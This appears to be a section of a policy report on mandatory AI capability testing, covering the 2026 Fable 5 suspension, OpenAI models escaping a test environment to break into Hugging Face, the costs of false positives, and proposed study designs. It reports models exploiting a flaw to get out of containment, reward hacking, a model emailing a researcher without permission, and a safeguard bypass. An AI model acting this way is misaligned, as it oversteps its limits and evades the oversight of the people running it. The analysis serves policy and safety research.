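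Nobody has proved that this was a false positive. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is very good at hacking, and Amazon's method did get past a safeguard. But the available evidence counts against the claim that the method gave attackers something new. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the public has not seen the government's analysis. Nobody can observe what attackers would have done with Fable 5 during those 18 days.

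A single case can show that something is possible and how it happens, but not how often. This one shows that an order aimed at some users can cut off all of them, and that a government can act on a safeguard failure before anyone has checked how much it matters. The check need not have taken long, since Anthropic said on the day of the order that other public models could find the same flaws. A blood laboratory would have repeated the test before acting on the result. Officials who feared an attack within hours might reasonably have restricted the model while they checked, but they could have said what finding would end the restriction.

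The case also shows the effect of an overly broad criterion. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that recalling models over narrow weaknesses of this kind would halt essentially all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have them. If that is right, the criterion has a specificity of zero. Anthropic has since proposed grading such weaknesses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover them. Amazon's discovery would probably have scored low on the first of these.

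Most critics of the episode wanted clearer rules, though opponents of AI regulation could cite it as a warning about giving governments the power to block models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the decision rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. A former Commerce official quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* called it an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. These are good arguments for agreeing in advance on what counts as a positive result, but one bad improvised decision doesn't prove that a formal system would make better ones.

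The government intervened in a second release that month. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. This restriction was less disruptive because it came before customers depended on the models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI caused harm while testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes an isolated test environment with one limited connection, to an internal service for downloading approved software. By exploiting a flaw in this service that nobody had known about, the models got into other parts of OpenAI's network and from there onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test and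 broke into its systems to get it.

Hugging Face saw thousands of automated actions over a weekend and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. The immediate consequences were limited. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system that is not monitored by default.

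OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August with a technical report, discusses several problems that contributed to the incident. They include reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly, and difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way to stop. It also discusses how far the company's safeguards covered internal evaluations. Removing a model's safeguards helps testers bring out its full ability but makes an escape more dangerous.

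Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. In that sense the screening tests had worked, but OpenAI's containment was not strong enough for the capabilities they indicated. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems, told Booth that the download service meant the environment was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect high-risk systems from the internet.

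The harm from such accidents should count against testing every model, dangerous or not, but one break-in isn't enough to estimate a rate of harm per test. Outsiders don't know how many evaluations developers run or how many escapes they don't disclose. Booth mentions two other containment failures in 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, where a model that was not supposed to have email access emailed a researcher. Together with the UK AI Security Institute's own incident, these suggest that the Hugging Face case was not a fluke.

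OpenAI was testing voluntarily, so a mandate didn't cause the break-in. A mandate would probably increase the number of risky tests, but it could also require physical isolation, live monitoring and a plan for shutting a test down. Testing could become more or less dangerous overall, depending on whether these precautions offset the risk from the additional tests. A law that required tests but ignored containment could easily increase the danger.

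### Measured and asserted costs of false positives

Critics of mandatory testing say that false positives would delay defensive tools, cut off researchers' access, burden small developers and teach people to ignore alarms. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others.

| Claimed cost | What people have observed | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed defensive tools | Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days; filters blocked Hugging Face's investigators | Attacks that succeeded because defenders lacked a tool |
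| Lost research access | Foreign partners regained Mythos 5 later than some American ones; a stricter filter blocked more harmless requests | Studies that researchers delayed or abandoned |
| Burdens on smaller developers | Nothing directly relevant, because no mandate for outside tests is in force | Costs per developer and the number that would leave the market |
| Alarm fatigue | More tornado deaths where warnings were often wrong | Whether AI regulators or companies would ignore flags |

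About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to restore Fable 5, arguing that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 filled the gap (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Many of the signatories presumably knew from their own work what they had lost, but the letter is expert opinion and does not measure the harm.

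The critics' two main arguments also weaken each other. If weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the bypass posed little danger, but defenders could also have used those models for the same tasks. Fable 5 may have been much better at other defensive work. Testing this would require comparing how quickly similar organizations repaired flaws with and without it.

The best-documented case of harm comes from Hugging Face. Staff analysing the attack sent logs full of real attack commands to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own computers and still finished within hours, so the delay was probably short. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data and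 any stolen passwords inside the company. A hospital without the staff or hardware to do the same would have been much worse off.

This false positive came from a filter on individual requests, not a test of a whole model, so it calls for a different remedy. Diana Kelley, a security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, says the problem is that no leading developer lets verified responders bypass the safeguards, not that the safeguards exist. A screening mandate could require developers to provide this access whenever a positive result led to a stricter filter.

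The June episode shows how each of the two kinds of error can lead to the other. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledges that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company did not say how much more often. If the original alarm was exaggerated, it is still disrupting programmers' work long after the models became available again.

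For smaller developers, the argument is plausible because legal advice and staff time cost small and large companies roughly the same. The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act does by requiring licensed assessments only of companies that spend billions. Exemptions work for known costs but less well for sudden orders. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, could survive 18 days without its newest models, but a start-up might not survive that long without its only product.

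South Korea's experience may be more relevant to alarm fatigue in AI than tornado warnings are. Thyroid diagnoses there fell by almost half in three years once people came to believe that doctors were diagnosing too many cases. If officials withdrew several AI models for reasons that later looked weak, developers and legislators might lose faith in all capability testing, including the tests that worked.

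### How researchers could study a mandate

No published study appears to have measured whether mandatory AI testing reduces harm. Any effect would be hard to measure because mandates are few and recent and catastrophes are rare. Comparing attacks in Massachusetts with attacks in a state without a mandate would be nearly useless, because the same models are sold almost everywhere and criminals could attack from anywhere.

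Comparing developers makes more sense than comparing places. The study of English cancer regions used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in one group with the change in another. Researchers could use this design to compare developers that come under a mandate at different dates. They could measure how many hours experts need to defeat each company's filters, how long the company takes to fix a reported weakness, and how many attacks investigators trace to its models. The experts should not know which companies the mandate covers.

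A regulator could strengthen this design by using a lottery to decide which developers start screening first. Qualified assessors will be scarce at first, so some developers will have to wait, and a lottery is a fair way to set the order. If six of 12 developers started immediately and six a year later, there would be 924 possible ways to divide them, and a large difference between the groups would be hard to dismiss as luck. With only six developers, there would be 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three, so luck alone would make all three early starters do better than all three late ones one time in 20.

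Researchers could make a rougher comparison without a lottery by using the European Union's compute threshold. Some models of similar ability, such as GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, fall on opposite sides of it. Researchers could check whether models just above the threshold have better safeguards than similar models below it. They would have to account for other differences, since many of the capable models below the threshold are Chinese and have open weights.

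Blind re-testing would address the narrower question of how many dangerous models the screen misses. A second team would examine cleared and flagged models without knowing the first team's results, using more computing power and newer methods. There are few enough frontier models that the second team could re-test every cleared one instead of a sample. But one year of results would still leave the miss rate very uncertain. If the second team found no dangerous models among 15 cleared ones, up to 18% of models that pass could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence, even assuming the second test never misses one.

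Organizers could include models that researchers had trained to have a dangerous ability and hide it. Medical laboratories check their work in a similar way, with samples whose contents only the organizer knows. Artificial cases may be easier to detect than real ones, so the results would show the best that the assessors could do, and a poor result would be a clear warning.

The harms of false positives are easier to study than the benefits of testing. When a developer restricts a model, it could offer early access by lottery to half of the qualifying hospitals, software projects and laboratories, then compare how quickly each half repaired flaws or finished experiments. In June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 organizations before others, but it chose them, so any later difference might reflect how they already differed from the rest. A lottery would have taken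 almost no extra effort, although officials would understandably want to put power grids and hospitals first.

All these studies need better records of smaller harms. Booth reports that the California and New York laws require developers to disclose safety incidents only when they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal the Hugging Face break-in. According to the New York law's sponsor, the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure. If developers had to report every escape from a test environment and the number of tests they ran, researchers could calculate the escape rate and see whether it fell after a mandate set containment standards.
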